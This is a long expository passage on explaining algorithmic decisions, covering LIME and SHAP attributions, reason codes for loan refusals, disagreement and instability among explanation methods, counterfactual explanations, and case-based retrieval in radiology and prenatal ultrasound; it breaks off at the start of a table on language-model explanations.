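On the COMPAS data, a tree-based model and a logistic regression model rated some of the same defendants high-risk. The main factor for these defendants was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the logistic regression model. A defendant could dispute a conviction that the court had recorded wrongly, but he can't change his age.

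Part of the difference comes from how the models work. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the distance between the person's value and the average, and no other feature affects it. In a tree-based model, a late payment can count for more if the applicant also has heavy debts. Thackshanaramana argues that where features really interact like this, more data won't make the reasons from the two kinds of model match.

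The exact figures are best read with some caution. The study used one version of SHAP for the tree-based models and another for logistic regression, which may account for some of the gap. When the study used LIME on five data sets, the gap between the two average correlations shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. (Different methods can also give different explanations of a single model, which is a separate problem.) In a further SHAP experiment with a slightly different set of models, the average correlation between tree-based and linear models was 0.525, not 0.415. The study also reports perfect agreement between copies of one tree-based model trained with different random seeds. This probably means very little, because that model makes no random choices at its default settings, so the copies were most likely identical.

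Even if the true figures are much lower, the officer has to be careful about what she claims. "The model we use counted your age most heavily" can be accurate, but another model that is just as good might not support "Your age is what makes you a risk." Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the correlations between several models for each case, and sending the case to a person for review if the average is below 0.5. In his test, a model left out of the average agreed with the others in 89.2% of cases with an average above 0.7 and in 34.1% of those below 0.5. But he set these thresholds on the same data he tested them on, and a lender would have to keep several models to use them.

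### Readable points for the wrong things

A readable model chosen from the Rashomon set can still use illegitimate factors. RiskSLIM and CORELS select features by how well they help predict the outcome, so they will use an unfair feature that predicts well unless the designer excludes it.

The parole score that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928 was one of the first scoring systems, and anyone could follow it. Rudin notes that it gave men points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", which raised their predicted risk of violating parole. A parole board could have told a prisoner exactly how much being a recent immigrant counted against him, and he could have checked both the fact and the addition. But even if the records showed that recent immigrants violated parole more often, the board would still have had to explain why being a recent immigrant should keep a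 man in prison.

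## Scores for how much each feature contributed

Burgess's parole board could read its points from a form. A lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees has no such form, so it may use a feature attribution method to calculate each feature's contribution after the model has scored an applicant. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both give every feature a number, but the numbers mean different things.

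### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, which exposed the snow in the husky classifier, imitates an opaque model near a single case. For a refused applicant, it works as follows:

1. It makes many altered copies of her record, for example with one late payment instead of two.
2. It runs the opaque model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results.
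5. It reports the simple model's weights as the explanation.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe imitations of this general kind as a search for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L(g, h) + λ × R(g)*

where *h* is the opaque model, *L* measures how badly *g* matches it, *R* measures how complicated *g* is, and *λ* is the price of complexity. In LIME, mismatches close to the applicant count most towards *L*.

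The loan scorecard is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its rules, such as −15 points for each late payment. These are rates of change, so they don't show how much the applicant's two late payments lowered her score compared with anyone else's. Ranking the rates also requires deciding how many percentage points of debt are comparable to one late payment.

The engineer also has to decide how far the copies may differ from the applicant. Suppose an opaque model takes 30 points from everyone whose debt ratio is above 40%, and an applicant has a ratio of 45%. If the copies have ratios between 42% and 48%, they all lose the 30 points, and LIME gives debt a weight of about zero. If the ratios range from 20% to 70%, debt gets a large weight.

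### Shapley values: sharing out a difference

SHAP divides the difference between two scores among the features. It uses a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The engineer chooses a reference group and starts from its average score. She then replaces the group's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, until she reaches the applicant's own score. A feature's contribution is the change in the score when its turn comes. Because this change can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

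*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

Here *φᵢ* is the contribution of feature *i*, and *n* is the number of features. The sum runs over every set *S* (a *coalition*) of features other than *i*. The value *v(S)* is the average score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

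Suppose a model takes away 10 points for late payments alone, 10 for high debt alone and 40 for both together. An applicant has both, and the reference applicant has neither.

| Order | Late payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | −10 | −30 |
| High debt first | −30 | −10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−20** | **−20** |

The combination costs an extra 20 points, and the two features share them equally.

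Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because ten features form 1,024 coalitions and 30 form more than a billion. Vidal and Ferry describe two common solutions. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of coalitions, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them exactly for one particular choice of *v*.

### What the axioms guarantee

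Many people prefer SHAP because of its mathematical properties. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four, and notes that no other attribution method has them all:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always have the same effect receive the same contribution.
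- **Uninformativeness:** a feature that never changes the model's output receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two smaller ones, a feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to each.

These properties leave only one way to divide the difference once the engineer has chosen *v*, but they don't determine how she should choose it. In the *interventional* version, she fills in the missing features from the reference group regardless of the applicant's known values, while in the *observational* version she uses people who share those values.

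Suppose the model ignores the age of an applicant's car, but people with old cars tend to have more debt. In the observational version, knowing that her car is old raises her expected debt, so the car's age receives a contribution even though the model never used it. Only the interventional version therefore satisfies uninformativeness. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), which calls that version "marginal", also prefers it for explaining a model. The interventional version seems safer for a refusal letter, which is allowed to name only factors that the lender scored.

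However, the interventional version can create impossible applicants. For example, in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) treat credit limit, balance and utilisation (balance divided by limit) as a single block, because replacing one without the others produces a record that nobody could have.

A contribution also doesn't measure how much evidence a feature adds about repayment. Suppose 10% of people with an applicant's payment history and other details default, but 20% of those who also use their credit cards as she does default. Taking card use into account raises her odds of default by a factor of 2.25. Sudjianto and Burakov use the natural logarithm of this factor, 0.81, to measure the evidence that card use adds. If payment history had already revealed most of her financial trouble, card use might add very little evidence,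 even if the model took away many points for it. The officer could still truthfully name card use as a reason for the score but would have trouble justifying its weight.

### Compared with whom?

In an additive model such as the scorecard, the order makes no difference, and Shapley values reduce to subtraction. A feature's contribution is the applicant's points minus the reference group's average. Here are the results for our refused applicant, with invented averages for two groups:

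| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | Gap | Those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 30 | −10 | 36 | **−16** |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 35 | 50 | **−15** | 37 | −2 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 20 | −10 | 8 | +2 |
| **Total** | **65** | **100** | **−35** | **81** | **−16** |

Her debt is the main reason for the low score when she is compared with all applicants. When she is compared with people who only just passed, the main reason is her late payments, and her two years in the job become a slight advantage. American credit rules allow either comparison. Both results are correct, but "Your debt was the main reason" is incomplete because it leaves out who she was compared with. The officer should say "Compared with all our applicants, you lost the most points on debt" or "Compared with people who only just qualified, you lost the most points on late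 payments."

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that existing Shapley-based methods give different attributions because each uses a different reference group, and that people should choose the group deliberately to suit their question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the usual comparison is with the model's average output, which may not be a result anyone expected. In our example, the average applicant scores 100 and passes easily.

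*Do not explain without context* (2021) explained one borrower's credit score against all applicants, then against only those who repaid and only those who defaulted, and the importance of the features changed with the comparison group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) shows how comparing a rejected person with the whole training set can make one of their feature values appear to count in their favour.

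Even "people who just passed" can describe more than one group. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov examined an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her missed payments were the main reason for her low score. They then compared her with narrowly passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average. Her credit use was now the main reason, although neither her record nor the model had changed. This is a single simulated case, so it can't show how often such reversals happen.

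### From contributions to reason codes

Lenders usually express their reasons in standard phrases known as *reason codes*, such as "too many late payments". A lender could select them like this:

1. Calculate each feature's contribution against the chosen reference group.
2. Add together the contributions of features that describe the same thing.
3. Remove the features that helped the applicant.
4. Sort the rest by size and keep the largest, up to about four.
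5. Print the standard phrase for each.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version for opaque models that compares a refused applicant with reference points in the region where the model approves people. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a similar procedure that an American bank proposed. The bank's procedure fixes the number of reasons in advance and ranks the possible sets of reasons by their mean contributions.

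The final list contains much less information than the contributions. If the lender compares our applicant with those who just passed and always prints two reasons, its letter will list late payments and then debt. She can't tell from the letter that late payments lowered her score by 16 points and debt by only 2, or that her time in the job slightly helped.

A list also hides interactions. The applicant who lost 40 points for combining late payments with high debt would see two equally important reasons, and might expect to recover half the points by fixing one of them. She would recover 30, and fixing the other would bring back the remaining 10.

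Correlated features can change which feature ranks first. Suppose the model used two features that recorded the same late payments, one from the bank and one from a credit bureau. The gap of 16 points could become two gaps of 8, and a feature with a gap of 10 would then rank first. Adding related features together prevents this, but the combined line can hide a fault, as it did for the payment histories of applicants A and B.

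### When methods disagree

Until 2022, researchers had paid little attention to what people do when two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

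The interviewees mostly ignored differences in the numbers, because LIME's weights and SHAP's contributions aren't on the same scale. They thought two explanations disagreed when the top features, their order or their direction differed. Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into measures such as *feature agreement*, the fraction of their top *k* features that two explanations share.

They then applied six methods to models trained on four data sets. For a neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, where each word was a feature, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. But when LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of a photograph, their rankings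 had a correlation of 0.90.

In a separate online study, data scientists and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

Some disagreement is expected because LIME estimates a local rate of change, while SHAP measures a difference from a reference group. With the 30-point penalty for debt ratios above 40%, LIME could give debt a weight of zero while SHAP gave it a contribution of −30, and both would be correct. But an officer who sees only the label "most important factor" in both displays can't tell that they measure different things.

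*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may make the models easier to explain. But the agreement would no longer be independent evidence that any of the explanations is right, because the developer trained the model to produce it.

### When one method disagrees with itself

In January 2026, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reported that SHAP can also give different reasons each time someone runs it. They kept the model, the person and the prediction the same, and repeated the explanation five times for each person. Each run used a new random sample of 100 people as the reference group. They then compared every pair of runs. These are the results for one type of neural network:

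| Data set | People | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

By a common measure of distance between two lists of numbers, the contributions themselves barely changed between runs on any data set. Hwang and colleagues suggest that on Give Me Some Credit many contributions were small and close together, so a slight change could reorder them. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

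They give the example of an applicant in the German Credit data whom the model considered a bad risk with a probability of 94%:

| Feature | Median contribution | Rank over five runs | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Current account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Amount of the loan | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Length of the loan | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 |
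| Existing loans | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 |

An officer who ran the tool once could have told this applicant that his existing loans were the second most important reason, but on another run they would have ranked eleventh. He was unusual, because for the median person in that data set, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so the runs could include every coalition. Most of the variation there probably came from comparing the applicant with a slightly different group of 100 reference people in each run. Using 1,600 reference people reduced the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%.

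Another remedy is to summarise the reference group as a small number of typical records, using k-means. The results hardly varied between runs, but they often differed from those obtained with the full reference group, because the summary changes the group that the applicant is compared with. For a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-group result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with ordinary random samples. Fixing the random seed also makes the results repeatable, because the software draws the same sample each time, but the choice of sample is still arbitrary.

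Lenders can avoid some of this instability. Hwang and colleagues studied general-purpose estimators, but a lender with a tree-based model can often use TreeSHAP, and one with few features can calculate every coalition against its whole reference group. A lender that must rely on samples should repeat the calculation before sending a letter. It could then name only the features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs. Hwang and colleagues use this rule as an illustration and haven't validated it.

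### When the deciding feature scores zero

A group of logicians has a more basic objection, which applies even to perfectly calculated SHAP scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) summarises the criticism, which began in 2023. In one of its examples, a model has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is 1.5 when B is 1 and −0.5 when B is 0. The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1, and all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

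| Known values | Average output | Do they guarantee an output of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | No |
| A | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1.25 | No |
| A and B | 1 | Yes |

Adding A first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it after B lowers it by 0.25, so A's SHAP score is 0. Adding B first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it after A changes nothing, so B's score is 0.25. Yet when A is 1, it determines the output regardless of B.

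Létoffé and colleagues call a feature *relevant* if its value belongs to some minimal set of values that guarantees the output. By this definition, A is relevant and B isn't. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can receive the largest score. In *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about database queries, other researchers observe that this criticism casts doubt on SHAP's theoretical guarantees.

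The critics want to keep Shapley's formula but change *v*, so that *v(S)* is 1 if the values in *S* guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. This correctly gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. Nobody can check every possible input to a complex model, so their tool, nuSHAP, can look for guarantees within a sample of cases instead. They compared its feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. The averages ranged from 0.84 on a small data set about flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits.

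SHAP's usual defence is that it has proved useful in much published research but, as Létoffé and colleagues reply, popularity can't establish rigour. A better defence is that the score of 0 for A is correct. It is the average of a rise and a fall, and it measures how far A moved the output from an average. It is a mistake to read this score as "A didn't matter", but a loan officer who sees a zero next to a feature will read it that way, so the criticism is serious for anyone who uses SHAP to give reasons.

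The repair doesn't solve the lender's problem either. On our scorecard, only all three of the applicant's values together guarantee a refusal. If her late payments and debt stayed the same, for example, five years in the job would give her 80 points, enough to avoid a refusal. Each value therefore gets a corrected score of one third. The equal scores are accurate, since an improvement in any one value could have reversed the decision, but they give the lender no way to choose a main reason.

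It is also unclear how often standard scores mislead in practice. The critics built their examples to show that the failure is possible. Their comparison on real data shows that the two kinds of score rank features differently, as expected of scores that measure different things.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

Suppose the lender suspects that its records of late payments contain mistakes. An applicant whose letter gives late payments as the main reason may check them and find the error that led to her refusal. But if the lender compares refused applicants with all applicants, her letter will list debt first, even though the scores behind it are correct.

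A lender could also choose the method, how to group features, how many reasons to print and, if it uses random samples, which run to keep. With two reference groups, two methods and five runs, it would have up to 20 explanations to choose from. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier research warning that providers may select explanations that are hard to contest.

One might hope that a test of faithfulness would identify the best explanation, but the tests can disagree too. Shanklin and colleagues examine three:

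- **Infidelity** measures how far the changes in output that the contributions predict are from the actual changes when someone alters the inputs.
- **Sufficiency** measures how well the named features support the output on their own.
- **Comprehensiveness** measures how much the support for the output falls without them.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt or has an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. "Bankruptcy" scores well on sufficiency because it is enough for a refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness because the lender would have refused her without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a lender could also pick the test that favours the explanation it wants. They argue that an organisation must justify its choice of test by the purpose of the explanation and the rules that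 govern it. They apply this approach to the American bank's procedure and find that the setting supports some of the bank's choices but does not settle others.

A lender can choose its method, reference group, feature groups and number of reasons before it sees any applicant, as it can with the model, and keep a record of them. But it could still choose a rule that suits it, such as a reference group that rarely puts the age of the car among the top four reasons. To check for this, an auditor could recalculate the reasons for thousands of past refusals with the other reference group and count how often the age of the car appears.

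## What would have changed the result, and similar past cases

A lender that uses Shapley values chooses whom to compare an applicant with, but an applicant who asks "Why?" usually has her own comparison in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other and concludes that their explanations are *contrastive*. People want to know why one thing happened rather than the alternative they expected, even when they don't mention that alternative, which Miller calls the *foil*.

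The right answer depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind. Suppose our refused applicant asks why the lender approved her colleague, who has the same debt ratio and the same two years in the job but only one late payment. The officer should name her extra late payment. Her debts also kept her score low, but they don't explain the different results, because her colleague has the same debt ratio. If she asks why the lender didn't offer her a smaller loan instead, the officer can't answer from the scorecard, because loan size isn't one of its inputs.

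According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher Peter Lipton held that explaining "why P rather than Q" requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of not-Q. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds his observation that this is often easier than giving a full account, because one only has to understand the difference between two cases. The philosopher Ruben doubted that all causal explanations are contrastive and thought that older theories could handle those that are. The officer doesn't need to settle this dispute, since her applicant has asked for a contrast.

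### Finding the nearest change

For someone who has just been refused, the obvious foil is approval, and a counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got one on £45,000. They look for the smallest such change by solving

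*min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

where *x* is the applicant's record, *x′* an altered copy, *f* the model, *y′* the output she wanted, and *d* the distance between the two records. The search works as follows:

1. The computer starts from a random altered record.
2. It adjusts the record step by step to make the whole expression smaller.
3. If the output is still too far from *y′*, it increases *λ*, which makes missing the target more costly, and adjusts the record again.
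4. It repeats the search from other starting points and keeps the best result.

Someone has to decide how to measure distance, because a year in a job and a percentage point of debt have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ*

where *MADₖ*, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* varies between people. It is the median of everyone's distance from the median value. A feature that varies a lot can therefore change a lot and still count as close.

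Our applicant has 65 points and needs 80. Any one of three changes would add the missing 15 points. The table shows how far each change would move the applicant at two hypothetical lenders that use the same scorecard but have different customers. Time in the job has a MAD of four years at lender A and two years at lender B. At both lenders, late payments have a MAD of 1 and debt ratios have a MAD of 10 percentage points.

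| Change | New total | Distance at lender A | Distance at lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late payment instead of two | 80 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Debt ratio of 30% instead of 45% | 80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Five years in the job instead of two | 80 | **0.75** | 1.50 |

Lender A would tell the applicant about her time in the job and lender B would tell her about her late payments, although both use the same scorecard.

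The formula adds up the differences without squaring them because this favours changes to only a few features. If lender A squared them first, the nearest record would have 1.7 late payments, a debt ratio of 42.9% and 3.7 years in the job. This record also reaches 80 points, but it would be odd to put in a letter because nobody can have 1.7 late payments.

### Keeping the search realistic

Wachter and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a model that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but their search returned impossible values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the smallest change that gave one Black student an average prediction was to raise the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and change the student's race to white.

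This is good evidence that the model's prediction depended on the student's race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the result depended on. An officer who reads "With a higher income, you would have been approved" can't conclude from that alone that nothing improper counted against the applicant.

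Vidal and Ferry describe how later methods restrict the search to a set of permitted records. A good counterfactual should be *actionable* (it changes only what a person can change), *plausible* (it describes someone who could exist), *sparse* (it makes few changes) and *robust* (it still works after a small change to the record or the model). Step-by-step searches can miss a valid counterfactual or propose a much larger change than necessary. For some kinds of model, including collections of decision trees, optimisation methods can prove that no smaller permitted change would alter the result.

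Several different suggestions may be more useful than the nearest one. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* describes a method called DiCE, which penalizes suggestions that resemble each other and lets the user limit how much each feature may change.

Plausibility rules can hide a fault, however. Applicant B, whose only late payment was nearly five years ago, lost 15 points because of a coding mistake that made recent late payments look good. An unrestricted search might suggest that he would have passed if his last late payment had been a month ago and he had made none in the past year. Nobody can have such a record, so the lender should leave this suggestion out of his letter, but an engineer would learn more from it than from a plausible one.

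### Which of the three should the officer state?

Each of the three changes is sufficient for our applicant to pass, so none is necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce one type of sufficient reason. The officer would overstate such a result if she told the applicant, "We refused you because of your late payments."

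*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that principal reasons are meant to show which factors dominated a decision, whereas counterfactuals are meant to show how to get a different one. A search for easy changes may hide the fact that the decision depended largely on something the applicant can't change. It could even convince her that the result was under her control.

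The officer should therefore choose according to what the applicant will use the answer for:

- If she wants to check the decision, the late payment is the most useful. She can compare it with her own records today, and correcting a mistake would reverse the refusal.
- If she wants to apply again, the debt ratio is the most useful, because she may be able to lower it by paying off debt.
- Five years in the job is just as true, but it means waiting for three years.

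The officer can mention every feature if there are only three, but if there are hundreds she has to choose among them. The distance formula is a poor guide to that choice because it depends on how much other customers vary. The Court of Justice has remarked that it might be enough to explain the effect of different data, but this doesn't settle which difference to report. As with feature attributions, the lender should decide in advance how it will choose the official reasons.

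The applicant could also say which changes she would consider. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied 41 people in realistic credit scenarios over two days. It proposes that people first judge whether a suggested change is acceptable, then how close it is to their current situation, using their own weights for the features. The participants were in the applicant's position, not the loan officer's.

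None of the three statements justifies the refusal, so the officer still has to explain why the lender considers debt, late payments or time in the job at all.

### A true counterfactual can be bad advice

*Recourse* means a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something. "With a debt ratio of 30%, the scorecard would have passed you" is a fact about the scorecard, but "Lower your ratio to 30% and you will get the loan" is a prediction about the applicant's life and the lender's future behaviour. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that people make when they treat the first statement as the second.

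**An action that changes one feature can change others.** Suppose our applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,800 towards her debts. She could lower her debt-to-income ratio to 30% by earning $6,000. But if she changes jobs to do so, her time in the job falls to zero and she loses 10 points. She would then need a ratio of 20%, which means earning $9,000. If she stays in her current job for a year, she gains 5 points, and a ratio of 35% is enough.

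**The lender's data determine which changes count as comparable.** In one lender's data, a year in a job may be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in another's, to $10,000. The burden on the applicant would be a better measure, but it differs from person to person and the lender doesn't know it. Finding out would mean asking about her health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues point out that this would invade her privacy in order to respect her autonomy.

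An explanation of what would have changed the result can wrongly assume that the features matter only for this decision. For example, someone who plans to move to a job with better health insurance shouldn't stay in their current job just to improve a credit score.

Advice based on a counterfactual assumes that the model won't change, that raising a given factor always helps or always hurts, and that there are only two outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date before the applicant has followed it. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long loses her advantage. Loans also differ in their interest rates, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive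 loan without mentioning that a different change would get her a cheaper one.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she needs $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false even if the counterfactual is correct.

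One proposal is for lenders to attach a card stating the conditions under which their advice holds. A sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice still holds if she saves more, but only if she doesn't open a current account. Changes to her job or number of dependants could also alter the result. An applicant is unlikely to guess the condition about the current account, and an officer who reads it will want to know why it is there.

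With our much simpler scorecard, the officer could say, "If nothing else in your file changes and we still use this scorecard, a debt ratio of 30% would bring you to 80 points."

### Counterfactuals in front of professionals

Doctors can use counterfactuals to understand a diagnosis as well as to plan a change. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) alters recordings of the heart's electrical activity until a model changes its diagnosis. The experts who reviewed the results all strongly preferred to see a single altered recording with the important parts highlighted, because it took less effort to read. For a heart attack, they expected the changes to appear in the signals from the affected region of the heart.

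A change to the input can alter the model's output without making medical sense, and a medically sensible change may have no effect. A doctor who sees a change in the wrong region has a reason to doubt the model's diagnosis, but she still has to find her own grounds for a different one.

These experts were more enthusiastic than the Colorado child-welfare screeners, who rarely found the page for trying out other values helpful. This may be because a cardiologist can see the difference between two recordings, while a screener can do little with a hypothetical change to a family's history. But the heart experts, like the screeners, only gave opinions of a display, which is weaker evidence than better diagnoses would be.

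### Retrieving similar cases

Professionals also reason from cases they have seen before. An *explanation by example* supports a recommendation with similar past cases instead of a list of features. For a loan, a lender can measure similarity with the same kind of distance as before. For images, a neural network first turns each picture into a list of numbers. The computer then compares the lists, often by the cosine of the angle between them,

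*similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It shows the user the past cases with the highest values.

In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) built such a tool for MRI scans of growths in and around the eye. They trained the network to give similar lists of numbers to images with the same label. The archive covers 77 conditions with verified diagnoses.

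Thirty-six radiologists tested the tool. Most had little or no experience with such scans. Each diagnosed eight cases, four of them with the tool, and could use other references throughout. A specialist who didn't know which diagnoses were made with the tool counted a diagnosis as correct if it would have led to the right treatment. The radiologists were right 73.6% of the time with the tool and 63.2% without it, and took about the same time either way.

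The result is encouraging but only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The tool also seems to have misled some people. Accuracy fell in 9 of the 48 cases, and in three of these it dropped from two thirds to zero, though only about three radiologists read each case in each condition. In a study of lung scans, *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, trainees' accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

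Rumberger and colleagues' tool makes no recommendation, so the radiologists used the past cases as evidence about the patient, not as an explanation of a model. If a hospital added the tool to a separate diagnostic model, the retrieved cases might look convincing but be unrelated to that model's output. To explain the model, the hospital would at least have to measure similarity between cases using the numbers the model itself computes for each case.

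### Models that compare parts of an image

A prototype network avoids this problem because it uses the comparisons to make its prediction. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, compares parts of a new image with *prototypes*, which are parts of images from its training data. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted it to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound scan of the head. Here is a simplified, invented calculation for the age band of 28 to 30 weeks:

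| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a 29-week scan | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Part of a 32-week scan | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Part of an 18-week scan | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **2.0** |

The network calculates a total for every band and chooses the highest. The weights come from training.

Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated ages from 65 scans, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and the model's prototypes. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The second improvement wasn't statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since the prototypes always came last. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

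The prototypes affected participants very differently, which the averages don't show. Six participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. The participant whose error grew most still found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded GA" (gestational age). Average confidence rose slightly with the prototypes.

Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, so they don't reach or defend an estimate by saying "this looks like that". One participant couldn't understand why some of the examples came from completely different ages. This may be because Nicolson and colleagues let each prototype count towards several age bands. The display also showed only four prototypes, which accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

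A sonographer who sees a highlighted patch of skull next to a similar patch from a 30-week scan can tell what the model compared, but not whether the thickness, curve or brightness of the bone made them similar. She can't give the resemblance as a reason for her estimate of gestational age unless she can name the shared property and knows that it changes with age.

### When a past case is a precedent

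Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, that each past case needs a reliable diagnosis, ideally from a tissue sample or another accepted test, and a record of what happened afterwards. Without these, even a very close match can mislead a professional who relies on it.

The cases must also be similar in the respect that matters for the decision. Spada and colleagues note that the shape of a growth matters for diagnosis, its change over time matters for judging a treatment, and its location and urgency matter in an emergency. Current systems combine all of these into one measure of similarity, and users can't choose which kind they want. A radiologist can treat a past case as a precedent if she can say what the two patients share, why it matters for this decision, and why their differences don't matter.

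A lender citing similar past cases can easily report its own decisions when it should report whether borrowers repaid. "We refused three people with records like yours" shows only that the lender is consistent, and it may have been wrong all four times. "Of 200 borrowers with records like yours, 60 stopped paying" is evidence about repayment. But the lender knows whether people repay only if it approved them, so it has few useful cases for applicants well below the pass mark, who are most likely to ask for a reason.

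The files behind past cases can also contain facts that the model never used. Suppose the emergency doctor with the asthmatic pneumonia patient asks for similar cases, and the tool finds five asthmatics who all recovered. From the outcomes alone, it looks safe to send the patient home. If the doctor opens the files and sees that all five received intensive treatment, she learns why they did well and can give that as her reason for keeping the patient in hospital.

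## Reasons written in words

The doctor who opened the five asthmatics' files still has to put what she learned into words. Software can do this for her, often with a *language model*, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate more. The four main ways to produce the explanation differ in what connects it to the recommendation.

| Method | What ties the text to the model | What can go wrong |
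|---|---|---|
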